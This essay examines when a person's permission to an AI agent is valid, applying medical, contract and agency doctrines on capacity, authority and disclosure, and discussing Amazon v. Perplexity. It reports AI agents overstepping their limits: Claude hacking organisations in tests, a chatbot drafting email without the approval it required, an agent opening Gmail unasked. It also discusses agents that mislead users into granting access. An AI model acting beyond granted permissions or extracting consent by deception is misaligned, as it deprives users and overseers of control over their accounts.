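# When Is Permission Given to an AI System Valid? Consent, Fraud, Duress and Capacity in Grants of Access and Resources

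## What does it mean for a person to give an AI system permission?

Consent is an act that permits another party to do something that would otherwise wrong the consenter. For example, an invitation permits a visit that would otherwise be trespass, and a patient's agreement permits an operation that would otherwise be battery. Philosophers, doctors and lawyers have spent more than a century working out when consent is valid, mostly for surgery, medical research, contracts and sex.

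People now also give permissions to AI agents, which are programs that combine a language model with other software so that the model can read files, send mail, buy things or change settings on a user's behalf. A user may give an agent a password, connect it to a mailbox, set its spending limit or press a button marked "Allow". Each of these acts is a grant. The person who makes the grant is the granter, and whoever asks for it is the requester, which may be the AI system or a company behind it.

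Some cases are easy to judge. The BBC reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's Claude had hacked three organisations during tests, a report that *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) cites among the dangers of agents. Nobody at those organisations had agreed to let it in. Permission is clearly present when a manager openly assigns a program an account and a budget for a job. The hard cases are those in which a person gave an AI system access because the system misled, pressured or persuaded them. The person's click is on record, but it is not obvious that it counts as valid permission.

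Computer scientists who design permission systems for agents have mostly not addressed those cases. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposals for letting users control what an agent may do, and all but one assume that the agent and the company providing it are benign. The designers are usually concerned with agents that make mistakes or follow hostile instructions planted in a web page or an email. Singh (2022) wrote in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* that consent "has not been studied in AI" and that programmers collected agreements without giving software any way to reason about them. Anyone who wants to know whether a misled user's grant is valid therefore has to apply, by analogy, doctrines written for patients and contracting parties.

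Suppose Dana manages a small firm's cloud account, the rented storage and computers that hold its files and run its website. The storage bill has crept up, and the firm has hired an AI agent to cut it. A vendor sells the agent, which runs on a model that another company built. The agent starts with a narrow role (a named bundle of permissions) that lets it see how much space each folder takes up. One morning it asks Dana for a wider role that would also let it move, compress and delete files anywhere on the account. Its message is accurate. Dana is well, unhurried and in charge of the account; she reads the message, thinks it over and approves. Nothing seems wrong with her permission. But if the message had left out the word "delete", or she had approved under a threat, or she had been a temp using a borrowed login, the same click might not have entitled anyone to use the wider role.

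### What consent does

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives the structure of consent as "A consents to B's φ-ing on A, under a certain description", where φ stands for any act. The formula applies whether B asked or A offered. In the cloud case, A is Dana, or the firm acting through her. B is whoever is behind the request, the act is the use of the wider role, and the description is what the message told her about it.

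How an action is described affects what a person has permitted, as an early American case shows. *A Modern History of Informed Consent and the Role of Key Information* (Bazzano, Durant and Brantley, 2021) begins its account in 1905 with Anna Mohr, who had agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was under anaesthetic, the surgeon found that ear less diseased than he had expected and operated on the left one instead, which made her hearing worse. She sued for assault and battery, and the Supreme Court of Minnesota agreed that he should have asked her first. Mrs Mohr had consented to ear surgery by this surgeon, but not to surgery on her left ear. Similarly, if the message to Dana had mentioned only moving files, her approval would not have covered deleting them, however much the deletions saved.

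The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd called this power the "moral magic" of consent. In *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation*, Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that a right puts a duty on other people, and that the holder of the right can lift that duty for a particular person and act. A doctor who freezes an early skin cancer off a patient's neck without saying anything violates the patient's right, even if the treatment is sound. If she first explains the procedure and the patient agrees, she violates no right. Property works in much the same way, and Singh remarks that consent is the difference between borrowing and stealing. The firm's right over its cloud account puts a duty on others to keep out, and Dana's approval lifts that duty for one requester. It follows that an act that would wrong nobody needs no consent, so an agent can look up the cloud company's published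 prices without asking Dana.

Valid consent is consent that makes the act permissible. A click, a signature or a spoken yes is only a token of consent, and people can give the token without validly consenting, as when a man hands his wallet to a thief with a knife. This difference matters more with software than in medicine because a computer usually records only the token. The log entry for the agent's wider role looks the same whether Dana understood the message, skimmed it or believed a lie.

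Philosophers disagree about whether consent is a state of mind or an outward sign, and Singh describes a problem with each view. If consent is a private mental act, it is hard to see how it could give someone else a new liberty. If it is a communication, it is hard to explain what happens when a person signals yes by mistake. In practice, medicine requires some sign and also considers the patient's comprehension and freedom in deciding whether the sign has force. Singh also borrows the legal philosopher Larry Alexander's distinction between wrongdoing, which is harming someone who had not truly consented, and culpability, which is acting without believing that they had. The vendor might therefore rely in good faith on Dana's click and still have no right to use the access it holds.

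Fields also differ over how much of a sign consent requires. A patient who sees the needle and silently holds out her arm has given what bioethicists call tacit consent. Doctors who treat an unconscious stranger rely on presumed consent, a guess about what the patient would have said, which some critics call a fiction. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, is much stricter. Under its guidance, *What is valid consent?*, consent to the use of personal data requires a clear affirmative act, so silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not count.

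AI agents have already produced a puzzle of this kind. Michael and Roesner tested the Claude chatbot's connections to other services with the permission setting at "Needs approval". The chatbot created an email draft without asking, and the record in the browser marked the action as requiring no approval. When they asked why, it said it had inferred permission from their prompt. A chatbot's account of its own workings is weak evidence, but if this one was accurate, the answer depends on what the prompt said. If the prompt asked for a draft, it was itself a sign of permission, like the outstretched arm. If it only made it likely that the user would want a draft, nobody had given any sign, and the permission was at best presumed. For personal data, the ICO does not accept consent that leaves any room for doubt. No such rule governs email drafts, and the researchers' complaint was the more practical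 one that a user could not switch off the behaviour without disconnecting the tool.

### Five elements and three defects

Bioethicists divide valid consent into five elements. Bromwich and Millum, who take the division from the standard textbooks, describe each element as necessary and the five together as sufficient:

- Capacity: the granter has the mental and legal ability to make this decision.
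- Disclosure: the requester tells the granter the relevant facts about what she would be permitting.
- Understanding: the granter grasps enough of what she is permitting.
- Voluntariness: the granter decides free of coercion and other controlling influence.
- A token: the granter gives an outward sign of agreement.

The list of conditions for valid consent took most of a century to assemble. The first American cases concerned surgery performed without the patient's consent. In *Pratt v. Davis*, decided in 1905, a surgeon admitted that he had misled his patient about an operation in which he removed her womb, and argued that her epilepsy made her unfit to decide. The Illinois court ruled for her. In 1914 Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that every adult of sound mind has a right to determine what happens to his own body, and that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault. These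 rulings did little to define what a patient must know before agreeing.

The fuller idea of consent came from a criminal trial at Nuremberg. In August 1947, American judges gave their verdict on 23 doctors and officials accused of crimes that included experiments on concentration camp prisoners, and set out ten rules for research on human beings. The first rule of *The Nuremberg Code* calls voluntary consent "absolutely essential" and includes most of the modern conditions for valid consent. The subject must have legal capacity, choose freely, have enough knowledge and comprehension to make an "enlightened decision", and learn the nature, purpose and hazards of the experiment beforehand.

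The phrase "informed consent" entered the law through the case of Martin Salgo. In January 1954, doctors injected a contrast agent into his aorta to look for a blockage, and the procedure left his legs permanently paralysed. *Martin Salgo and the Dawn of Patient Autonomy* (Raper, 2025) recounts that a jury awarded him $250,000, but Judge Absalom Bray reversed the verdict in 1957 because the trial court had applied a mistaken theory of negligence. Bray's opinion also discussed a doctor's duty to disclose the facts a patient needs, which Raper finds more nuanced than people generally suppose.

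Research ethics followed after 1972, when Americans learned that the Public Health Service had been running a study of untreated syphilis in Black men at Tuskegee. Congress created a national commission, whose Belmont Report of 1979 names three parts of consent: information, comprehension and voluntariness. The commission dealt with capacity separately, deriving from respect for persons both a duty to acknowledge autonomy and a duty to protect people whose autonomy is diminished (HHS, *Read the Belmont Report*). Meanwhile, the philosophers Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made autonomy, a person's government of her own choices, the leading justification for requiring consent. Faden and Beauchamp's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986) is one of the textbooks behind the five-part list.

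Contract lawyers came to the same ground from the opposite side. They start by assuming that an agreement binds, and then name the defects that undo it. The legal scholar Duncan Kennedy, whom Bromwich and Millum quote, named fraud, duress and incapacity, and called these exceptions "constitutive of the model of free contract". Set against the elements, they line up roughly like this:

| Legal defect | What has gone wrong | Element that fails |
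|---|---|---|
| Incapacity | The granter cannot make this decision | Capacity |
| Fraud | The requester has deceived the granter | Disclosure, and often understanding with it |
| Duress | A threat has produced the agreement | Voluntariness |

The pairing is a reconstruction, and the row for fraud is open to dispute. The Nuremberg judges listed fraud and deceit alongside duress as things that undermine free choice. Bromwich and Millum similarly argue that a requester who withholds relevant facts takes control of the decision and so makes it less voluntary. On that view, fraud and duress both make a decision less voluntary by taking control of it.

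No separate defect corresponds to a lack of understanding, and the two traditions treat it differently. Suppose that nobody deceives Dana but she fails to grasp what the wider role allows. On the usual view in bioethics, her consent is invalid. In most commercial transactions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the law does not require anyone to disclose all relevant information or to check that the other side has understood it. The traditions also differ on changes of mind. Someone who has signed away a car cannot take the signature back, whereas a patient can usually stop an invasive treatment at any point.

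Dana's case resembles both. Her firm bought a service, which is commerce, but the agent will keep acting inside the account for months, which is more like being under medical treatment. Bioethics offers a rule of thumb for such mixed cases. The need for robust consent rises with the risk and impact of the act, and with the conflicts of interest and lack of supervision of the person performing it, so a routine blood test requires very little and surgery requires a lot. By analogy, letting an agent see folder sizes is like the blood test, while letting it delete anything on the account, when a vendor earns a fee and no one is watching, is much closer to surgery.

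### What people grant to AI agents

The broadest grant is a credential, such as a password or an access key. An agent with Dana's password could do whatever Dana can, and the log would show its acts as hers. Security researchers have been looking for narrower grants. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) covers credentials with explicit limits, and arrangements in which a separate custodian keeps the credential, checks the grant and carries out the operation itself.

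More often, a user gives the agent access to an account or folder without sharing the password. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial products that work this way in May and June 2026. Two were chatbots linked to the user's other accounts, two were desktop agents, and one, ChatGPT's agent mode, controlled a remote web browser. For each linked tool, the Claude chatbot offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". "Needs approval" is meant to produce single approvals, in which the agent prompts the user to allow or refuse one action. "Always allow" creates a standing permission, which covers future actions without further prompts. In ChatGPT's agent mode, the researchers found no way to set permissions for the remote browser, and the agent opened Gmail there without asking, although ChatGPT needed permission to do so elsewhere. In effect, the user gave one very broad permission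 by starting the task.

A person who approves an AI system's actions one at a time can decide on each, but the repeated requests wear down her attention (approval fatigue). A standing permission avoids those requests, but it requires her to agree to actions before she can see them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes using both, with standing permissions as the default only for routine, low-stakes tasks whose results can be reversed.

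A person can also grant an AI system money or computing power, for example by giving it a card number, a budget or a quota of processor time. Using these resources consumes them, whereas reading a file leaves it intact. If an agent spends a budget on the wrong thing, the granter can withdraw permission but may still lose the money.

An agent can also receive authority to act in someone's place. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) gives the example of an employee's AI assistant that inherits the employee's rights to open company documents. Most writers want such authority to narrow as it is passed on. Under the scheme in *Delegation Rights* (2026), an agent never gets more authority than the account holder has. Under the scheme in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, an agent that passes part of a job to another agent may hand over only the access that part requires.

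Dana's wider role is several of these at once. It is an account permission, it stands until someone removes it, and it is a grant over money because the cloud company charges for storage. It is also much broader than she had in mind. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, recommends that designers keep an agent's permitted actions separate from the task its user set. The role lets the agent delete any file, but Dana asked it to cut the bill. If consent is always consent under a description, her request is a better guide to what she permitted than the role, which only sets the technical limit on what the agent can do. The ICO reasons the same way about a customer who drops a business card into a prize-draw box in a coffee shop. She has agreed to the use of her number for the draw but not for marketing, even though the shop now has the number.

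### To whom the permission runs

When a surgeon asks for permission, B is plainly the surgeon, but when software asks, B could be the operator, which runs the agent and sells its services (here the vendor); the developer, which built the underlying model; or the AI system itself.

Singh separates principals, who are people and organisations, from agents, the software that helps them. This suggests that permission is given to a principal rather than to the system. If consent works by releasing someone from a duty, its recipient must have duties, and on the ordinary view that recipient is a company, with the software as its instrument. The company asks Dana for permission through the agent, as it might through a form on a counter. A reader who thinks that AI systems can have duties of their own could put the system in B's place, and the structure of consent would allow it.

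Dana's firm hired the agent, which complicates the question of consent. *Delegation Rights* treats an authorised agent as the account holder's proxy, so on its view Dana is equipping her own representative. But the vendor has its own interests, and may earn more when the agent does more or want the firm's files for some other purpose. Where the vendor's interests differ from the firm's, Dana's permission involves consent between separate parties.

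Under data protection law, which addresses a similar problem, a request for consent must name the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, and any other controller that will rely on the consent. The ICO does not require it to name processors, which handle data on a controller's instructions. A company that buys a list of people who have "consented" may rely on their consent only if the original request named that company. Applied to Dana's approval, these rules would let the developer process the firm's files for the vendor, but not for its own purposes, such as training its next model, unless the message had named the developer. The rules cover only personal data, so for the many files that contain none, the argument is only an analogy.

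Engineers want records to identify the software itself. *Overlaying Governance* requires agents to have a distinct identity and not to impersonate users, and other designs bind that identity to the party on whose behalf the agent acts. The log would then show that a particular agent, acting for a particular company, received the wider role, which makes the chain easier to follow. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) lists the spread of AI systems across many actors and stages as one reason why meaningful consent to them is hard to maintain, and users may well overlook the company at the far end. Only one of the 21 proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed guards against the agent's provider receiving the user's private data.

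The companies may still be responsible for consent when their software asks for it. Under *The Nuremberg Code*, everyone who initiates, directs or engages in an experiment must ascertain the quality of the subject's consent, and nobody may delegate that duty "with impunity". The judges were thinking of senior doctors and their juniors, but if the rule extends to AI agents, a vendor is responsible for how its agent got Dana's approval, even if no employee saw the message.

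It can also be unclear who should fill the place of A. The firm's storage holds customers' records, and the customers have no say in what Dana approves. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) asks whose consent governs when an agent's actions affect bystanders who never dealt with it. Dana can release the vendor from its duties to her firm, but it is not obvious that she can waive its duties to the customers.

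## Who is able and entitled to give the permission?

A permission can be invalid because the person giving it lacks the capacity or the authority to grant it. A ten-year-old who inherits a house owns it but lacks the capacity to sell it, because the law does not yet let her make that kind of decision. An estate agent may understand the sale perfectly, but he has no authority to sell the house unless the owner has asked him to. A successful login does not rule out either problem.

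### How doctors judge capacity

Doctors have long practice at judging whether someone can make a decision. Many of them look for four abilities that the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso set out in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1988:

- expressing a choice, and keeping to it long enough for others to act on it;
- understanding the relevant information, which an assessor can check by asking the patient to put it in her own words;
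- appreciating that the information applies to her own situation;
- reasoning with it, by comparing the options in the light of what she wants.

Appelbaum and Grisso wrote about hospital patients, but the same abilities matter, with little change, when people give permission to AI systems. For example, a man in a manic episode might give a trading agent his life savings. He can state his choice clearly and explain accurately how the agent trades, but he lacks appreciation because he cannot take seriously the possibility that he will lose the money.

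Two court cases about gangrene show how much can depend on that ability. In 1978 a Tennessee court considered Mary Northern, aged 72, whose feet had turned black. She was lucid on most subjects but insisted the blackness was dirt, and the court found she could not decide about amputation. In *Re C*, an English case reported in 1994, a patient with paranoid schizophrenia in a secure hospital also refused an amputation. He believed he had been a great doctor, but he understood what the surgeons told him about his foot, believed it and weighed it up, and the judge upheld his refusal.

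So neither a diagnosis nor clear conversation about other things settles whether a person can give permission. When Grisso and Appelbaum tested hospital patients in the 1990s, most of those with schizophrenia did no worse on any given measure than the comparison groups, and a minority with severe difficulties lowered the average. England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 ties capacity to a particular decision at a particular time, and an unwise choice is not enough to show incapacity. By extension, a woman with early dementia may be able to decide whether an AI agent should run her calendar but not whether it should run her pension, though she may be able to make the second decision on a good morning.

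### Do riskier decisions demand more?

Mental abilities come in degrees, so someone has to decide how much ability is enough for competence. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued in *Deciding for Others* (1989) that the standard should rise with the possible harm. A standard that is too high takes decisions away from people who could have made them, while one that is too low lets people come to harm through choices they were not competent to make. Buchanan and Brock held that the second mistake matters more as the possible harm grows. On their view, a patient with meningitis might be competent to accept antibiotics but, in the same state of mind, not competent to refuse them.

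Many philosophers find that result hard to accept. Mark Wicclair objected that accepting and refusing a treatment require the same facts and the same reasoning. If doctors apply the strict test only to patients who refuse, then a finding of capacity partly depends on whether the patient agreed with the doctor. Charles Culver and Bernard Gert argued that a competent person can make a seriously irrational decision, and that anyone who overrides it should defend that openly as paternalism instead of calling her incompetent. A compromise is to keep the standard for capacity fixed but require the assessor to be surer that the patient meets it when more is at stake.

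The critics' complaint has less force when an AI agent is asking for access, because granting access is usually riskier than refusing it. If Dana refuses the wider role, the storage bill stays high and nothing else happens. A standard that rises with risk would therefore be stricter for her approval than for her refusal, and it would give the vendor no excuse to override a refusal. Medicine has a similar asymmetry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that a "no" to an intervention in one's body often stands even when the patient lacks the capacity or information for an autonomous "yes". Refusal is sometimes the riskier answer, as when an agent asks to close a security hole during an attack, and the critics' complaint then applies in full.

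It is less clear who should assess capacity. A doctor has professional duties to the patient and can ask a colleague for a second opinion, whereas the vendor never meets Dana and earns a fee when she says yes. A firm that takes the risk-related view seriously would probably do better to require a second employee's approval for any role that can delete files than to rely on the vendor to notice that an employee is unwell.

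### Minors, mental illness and drink

Contract law has its own tests of capacity. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarised the US rules in its *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), which courts often follow although no legislature enacted it. Section 12 presumes that people have full capacity and lists the exceptions, which sections 13 to 16 explain. Most of these exceptions make a contract voidable, so that it binds until the protected person cancels it, but some make it void, so that it never has any effect.

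| Section | Who | Effect | Does the other party's knowledge matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | A person whose property is under guardianship because of mental illness or defect | Void | No |
| 14 | Anyone under eighteen | Voidable | No |
| 15 | A person whose mental illness prevents a reasonable understanding of the transaction | Voidable | Only later: a fair contract may stand after performance if the other party did not know |
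| 15 | A person who understands but, through mental illness, cannot act reasonably about the transaction | Voidable | Yes, the other party must have had reason to know |
| 16 | A person too drunk or drugged to understand or act reasonably | Voidable | Yes, the other party must have had reason to know |

The second rule in section 15 follows a New York case of 1969. Grace Ortelere, a teacher on leave after a breakdown, changed her pension so that it would pay her more each month and leave her husband nothing. She died about two months later. Before making the change, she had sent the retirement board lucid questions about her options. The state's highest court let her husband argue that her illness had prevented her from choosing rationally, although her choice would have stood under a test of understanding alone. The court also noted that the board had known of her leave and the reason for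 it.

For most grants to AI systems, the right-hand column of the table matters most. A shop assistant can see that a customer is drunk, but a vendor that receives only a web form cannot. An agent that has talked with someone for three hours falls in between. Its record may include an account of the evening's drinking, misspelt messages and a sudden wish to raise the spending limit. If the same facts would have given a human salesman reason to know that the customer was drunk, it seems reasonable to treat the vendor as having reason to know, even if no employee read the record. This extends section 16, and a vendor would reply that it cannot be responsible for noticing everything its software records.

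A fifteen-year-old who signs up for a shopping agent can usually cancel the contract, however mature she is and even if the vendor did not know her age. If she also connected her father's card to the agent, a separate objection is that the money was not hers to commit.

### Is lack of expertise a kind of incapacity?

None of these rules protects people merely because they are inexperienced. This is a problem for the argument that nobody is competent to authorise an advanced AI system, and that every grant to one is therefore invalid. The argument assumes that a person can consent only to what she is able to understand. What a capable agent will do with broad access, it continues, depends on reasoning that its user could not follow, and perhaps on skills that no human has.

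Some evidence supports the middle step. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, which reports a workshop of thirty experts held in Valencia in March 2026, warns that when many agents interact, there may be more components than a human analyst can reason about, and suggests that people may need AI assistance to supervise the agents. It also notes that an agent may act faster than anyone can review, and that a supervisor may see only the final result of a long chain of steps.

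The usual reply is that patients consent to surgery they could not perform. A woman who agrees to a heart bypass does not need to know how to stitch an artery. She needs to know what the surgeon means to do, what may go wrong and what will happen if she declines, and then to decide whether the operation is worth it to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry traces the opposite view to Plato, who thought that a sick man must submit to the physician just as citizens should submit to those able to rule. Defenders of consent answer that patients usually know their own interests best and care about them most, and that medical training teaches doctors little about what else matters in a patient's life. Dana, likewise, knows which of the firm's old folders hold the tax records. An agent may be far better than she is at compressing files but no better placed to decide which ones the firm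 can do without.

The reply works against the general claim, but surgery differs from the use of AI agents because the medical profession understands bypasses even when the patient doesn't. Other surgeons can check the plan, and hospitals have records of how many patients died. With a new AI system that has new abilities, perhaps nobody can say how often it will do something disastrous, so the people Dana trusts may be guessing.

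Even so, this is a lack of information, which affects experts as much as novices. People can validly join the first human trial of a drug, provided the researchers tell them that the risks are largely unknown. Treating the lack of information as incapacity would also make it hard to find a suitable person to decide. When a patient lacks capacity, a relative or another proxy decides, but if nobody is competent to authorise an advanced system, there is no proxy. If only specialists are competent, many of the eligible people work for the companies asking for permission. The argument supports smaller grants, which people can understand, better than it supports the claim that nobody has the capacity to make any.

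Suppose Dana is a trainee in her second week. The owner has put her in charge of the cloud account, and she receives the request to approve a "storage administrator role". She thinks a role is a job title and that the agent wants to be on the staff list, so she approves. Her four abilities are intact. If someone told her what a role is and that this one allows deletion, she could understand the explanation, see what it meant for the firm's files and decide. A doctor who found a patient in this position would explain again, and would question the patient's capacity only if she still could not use the information.

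The trainee's approval may well be invalid, but because of what the vendor told her or what she understood, not because she lacked capacity. The owner cannot escape the vendor's contract by pleading that Dana was incompetent, since the *Restatement* does not list inexperience as a form of incapacity. The vendor also cannot answer a complaint by pointing out that she is an adult of sound mind.

### Permission from the wrong person

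Now suppose Dana has run cloud accounts for fifteen years. She knows what the role allows, has checked the backups and thinks the request is sensible. But the firm's owner has told her that nobody may give outsiders the power to delete records without his approval, and she goes ahead because he is on holiday. Explaining more to her would not make her permission valid, because the files belong to the firm and the owner has reserved this decision for himself.

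An old legal maxim holds that nobody gives what he does not have. Being able to choose freely does not expand what a person has a right to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates this with organ waiting lists. A patient may autonomously refuse to wait his turn, but he gains no right to a kidney due to someone else. Computer systems make it easy to confuse ability with entitlement, because the control panel lets Dana assign the role whether or not she is entitled to.

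The firm might still be legally bound. Under American agency law, an employee has actual authority when she reasonably believes, from what her employer has told her, that he wants her to do the act. She has apparent authority when something the employer said or did leads an outsider to reasonably believe that she may do it. Dana has no actual authority here, but if the owner introduced her to the vendor as the person who runs the account, she probably has apparent authority, and the vendor could hold the firm to the arrangement. The owner could also ratify her decision when he comes back, which would give it the same effect as if he had made it himself.

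A human salesman would not normally know the firm's internal rules, but the vendor's AI agent already has some access to the firm's systems. If the agent had read the owner's instruction, the vendor could hardly claim to have reasonably believed that Dana was free to approve. This assumes that the law would treat what the agent read as known to the vendor, which is the same open question that arose with the drunken customer.

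The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, decided a human version of the case in 2016. David Nosal had left the recruitment firm Korn/Ferry to set up a competitor. His associates, who had also left, kept using the firm's database with the password of his former assistant, who still worked there and had let them have it. The court upheld Nosal's conviction for computer fraud because the firm had withdrawn the former employees' access, and the assistant had no power to restore it, even with a valid password.

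*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* includes both ability and entitlement in its account of human oversight. A supervisor needs the power to intervene, enough access to understand the situation, authority to act, and procedures for escalating a problem. A firm that put the trainee or the expert "in the loop" would not have oversight, because the trainee lacks the understanding and the expert lacks the authority.

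### Other people's data

When a user connects an agent to his mailbox, he also exposes everyone who has written to him. The agent could read his sister's message about her divorce, for example, though she never agreed to that. In the best-known precedent, about 270,000 people installed a Facebook personality quiz whose data later reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The app could also collect information about their friends, and Facebook estimated in 2018 that up to 87 million people might have been affected. The people who took the quiz could not have consented on behalf of their friends, even if they had fully understood it.

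This does not mean the user needs his sister's permission for everything. She sent him the message, and she would probably not object if a secretary sorted his post. An agent that finds her message so that he can answer it is doing much the same. It would be different if the agent's provider kept the message to train a model or build a profile of her, because she has no obligation to the provider and he cannot waive her claims against it. Whether her permission is needed depends on what people can reasonably expect when they write to someone, so a doctor's inbox calls for more care than a friend's.

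European data protection law draws a similar line. It exempts a person's purely private or household use of data, but the exemption does not cover the companies that supply the means of processing it. Those companies need their own lawful basis for using the sister's data. The law recognises bases other than her consent, but her brother's click does not provide one.

### Can the platform refuse? *Amazon v. Perplexity*

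Even the owner's approval might not be enough for Dana's agent, because the account is on a cloud company's computers and that company may not want agents there. Over the past year, American courts have considered this problem in a dispute about shopping.

The main statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed to combat hacking. It punishes anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by going beyond the access they have. Victims with losses of at least $5,000 in a year can sue. Courts have often read the Act narrowly. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit, in an earlier appeal in Nosal's case, warned against turning an anti-hacking law into a general law against misappropriation. In *Van Buren* (2021) the Supreme Court considered a police officer who had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. The court asked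 whether he was entitled to access the information. Because he was, his bad purpose did not make the search a crime under the Act.

The closest precedent for AI agents is *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a website that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks, and users gave it access to their Facebook accounts. It caused promotional messages to be sent through Facebook, and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit held Power liable. It compared the case to a man who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank. The man needs permission from both the friend, who controls the box, and the bank, which controls the building.

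In 2025 the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a browser with an optional assistant that can log in to a user's account on a shopping site, look for products and buy them. Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that it would not allow this. On 31 October 2025 Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of refusing to operate transparently and of intruding covertly (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Much of the dispute was about the line of text that a browser sends to a website to identify itself. Perplexity chose not to identify the assistant there, which made it harder to block. Amazon sued in November.

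In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending trial, against Perplexity, finding strong evidence that its Comet browser entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she relied on *Power Ventures*, and her ruling applies the bank's logic that the customer's permission was real but not enough. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) raises the question of whether a website's terms of service should override a person's decision to let an agent use her own account. Knight First Amendment Institute lawyers told the appeals court that journalists and researchers also rely on tools to which users lend their accounts, and that the hacking laws should not reach them.

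The Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction on 4 August 2026. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote for a three-judge panel that Amazon would probably fail at the first step, because Perplexity had not "accessed" Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the user's own machine. The assistant takes screenshots there, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site, but those servers never communicate with Amazon's. The statute applies to "whoever" gains access, which means a person or a company, and the assistant is "a tool, not a person". So the customer entered Amazon's site, with the assistant's help.

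The panel distinguished *Power Ventures* because the earlier court had assumed access without discussing it. It also worried that if Perplexity was accessing Amazon illegally, customers who used Comet to buy things there might be guilty of helping it. Since the Act is mainly a criminal statute, the judges resolved any doubt against liability.

The decision favours user choice, but it does not establish that a user's permission is sufficient. The panel did not reach the question of authorisation because it treated the customer as the one accessing Amazon's site, so nobody else needed Amazon's permission. If a company controlled its assistant more closely, a court might find that the company had also accessed the site, and would then have to decide whether the customer could authorise that access. Smith left that possibility open, along with other kinds of claim, and added in a footnote that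 Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. A customer may therefore be entitled to let Perplexity see her order history and still breach Amazon's terms by sending an agent to the site.

Amazon turned to those terms. It had asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling, but the court left it in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court about its servers. The evening before, Amazon had begun to block Muse, an assistant made by Meta, with a notice that unauthorised agents breach the conditions its customers have accepted. Amazon objects that Muse does not identify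 itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says the details go into secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them.

Amazon has a commercial interest in which AI agents can use its customers' accounts. It sells its own AI shopping products, and Perplexity called the lawsuit an attempt to keep out agents that cannot see Amazon's advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. The panel thought an injunction would limit consumer choice and found Amazon's evidence of lost goodwill and security risks weak.

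The panel thought an injunction would limit consumer choice and found Amazon's evidence of lost goodwill and security risks weak.

After the case returned to the trial court, the judge indicated at a hearing on 20 November that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December the judge dismissed part of the amended lawsuit but let Amazon continue with its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The August ruling covered only the facts then before the panel, which involved a browser running on the user's own machine, so these claims could still lead a court to decide whether a customer's permission is enough when the platform has said no.

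## What must the person be told?

Suppose Dana is able and entitled to decide about the cloud account. Her approval may still be invalid because the vendor left something out of its request. She cannot weigh a risk nobody has mentioned, and the vendor usually knows far more than she does about what its agent will do with the wider role. Doctors have the same advantage, and courts have spent more than fifty years working out how much doctors must tell their patients.

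### Three standards from medicine

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets out three legal standards for what a doctor must tell a patient:

- the professional standard: whatever doctors customarily mention;
- the reasonable person standard: whatever a reasonable patient would find relevant;
- the individual standard: whatever this patient would find relevant, given what he cares about, even if his priorities are unusual.

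In 1972 a federal appeals court in Washington rejected the professional standard in *Canterbury v Spence*. A surgeon had operated on a young man's back without mentioning that about one such operation in a hundred causes paralysis, and the patient lost the use of his legs. The judges doubted that doctors had any real custom about what to tell people, and feared that courts would mistake the lack of a custom for a custom of silence. Their main reason was that the decision belongs to the patient, so the profession should not control what he gets to know. They held that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant. Doctors need not list every remote danger or commonly known ones such as infection, but even a very small chance of death may be significant. The judges admitted that the individual standard would be best for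 patients, but declined to adopt it because doctors would have to guess at concerns they could hardly know about.

The UK Supreme Court went part of the way in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, and there was a 9 to 10 per cent chance that her baby's shoulders would stick during birth. Her obstetrician withheld this because she believed that women who knew would ask for caesareans, and that these were not in their interests. The shoulders did stick, and the baby suffered severe injuries. The Scottish courts had concentrated on the chance of grave harm to the baby, which was small. The Supreme Court held that the doctor should have told Montgomery about the risk of the shoulders sticking, which is itself a dangerous and traumatic emergency for the mother. Under its test, a risk matters if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably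 attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. No percentage determines which risks matter, and a patient may say that she would rather not hear about them.

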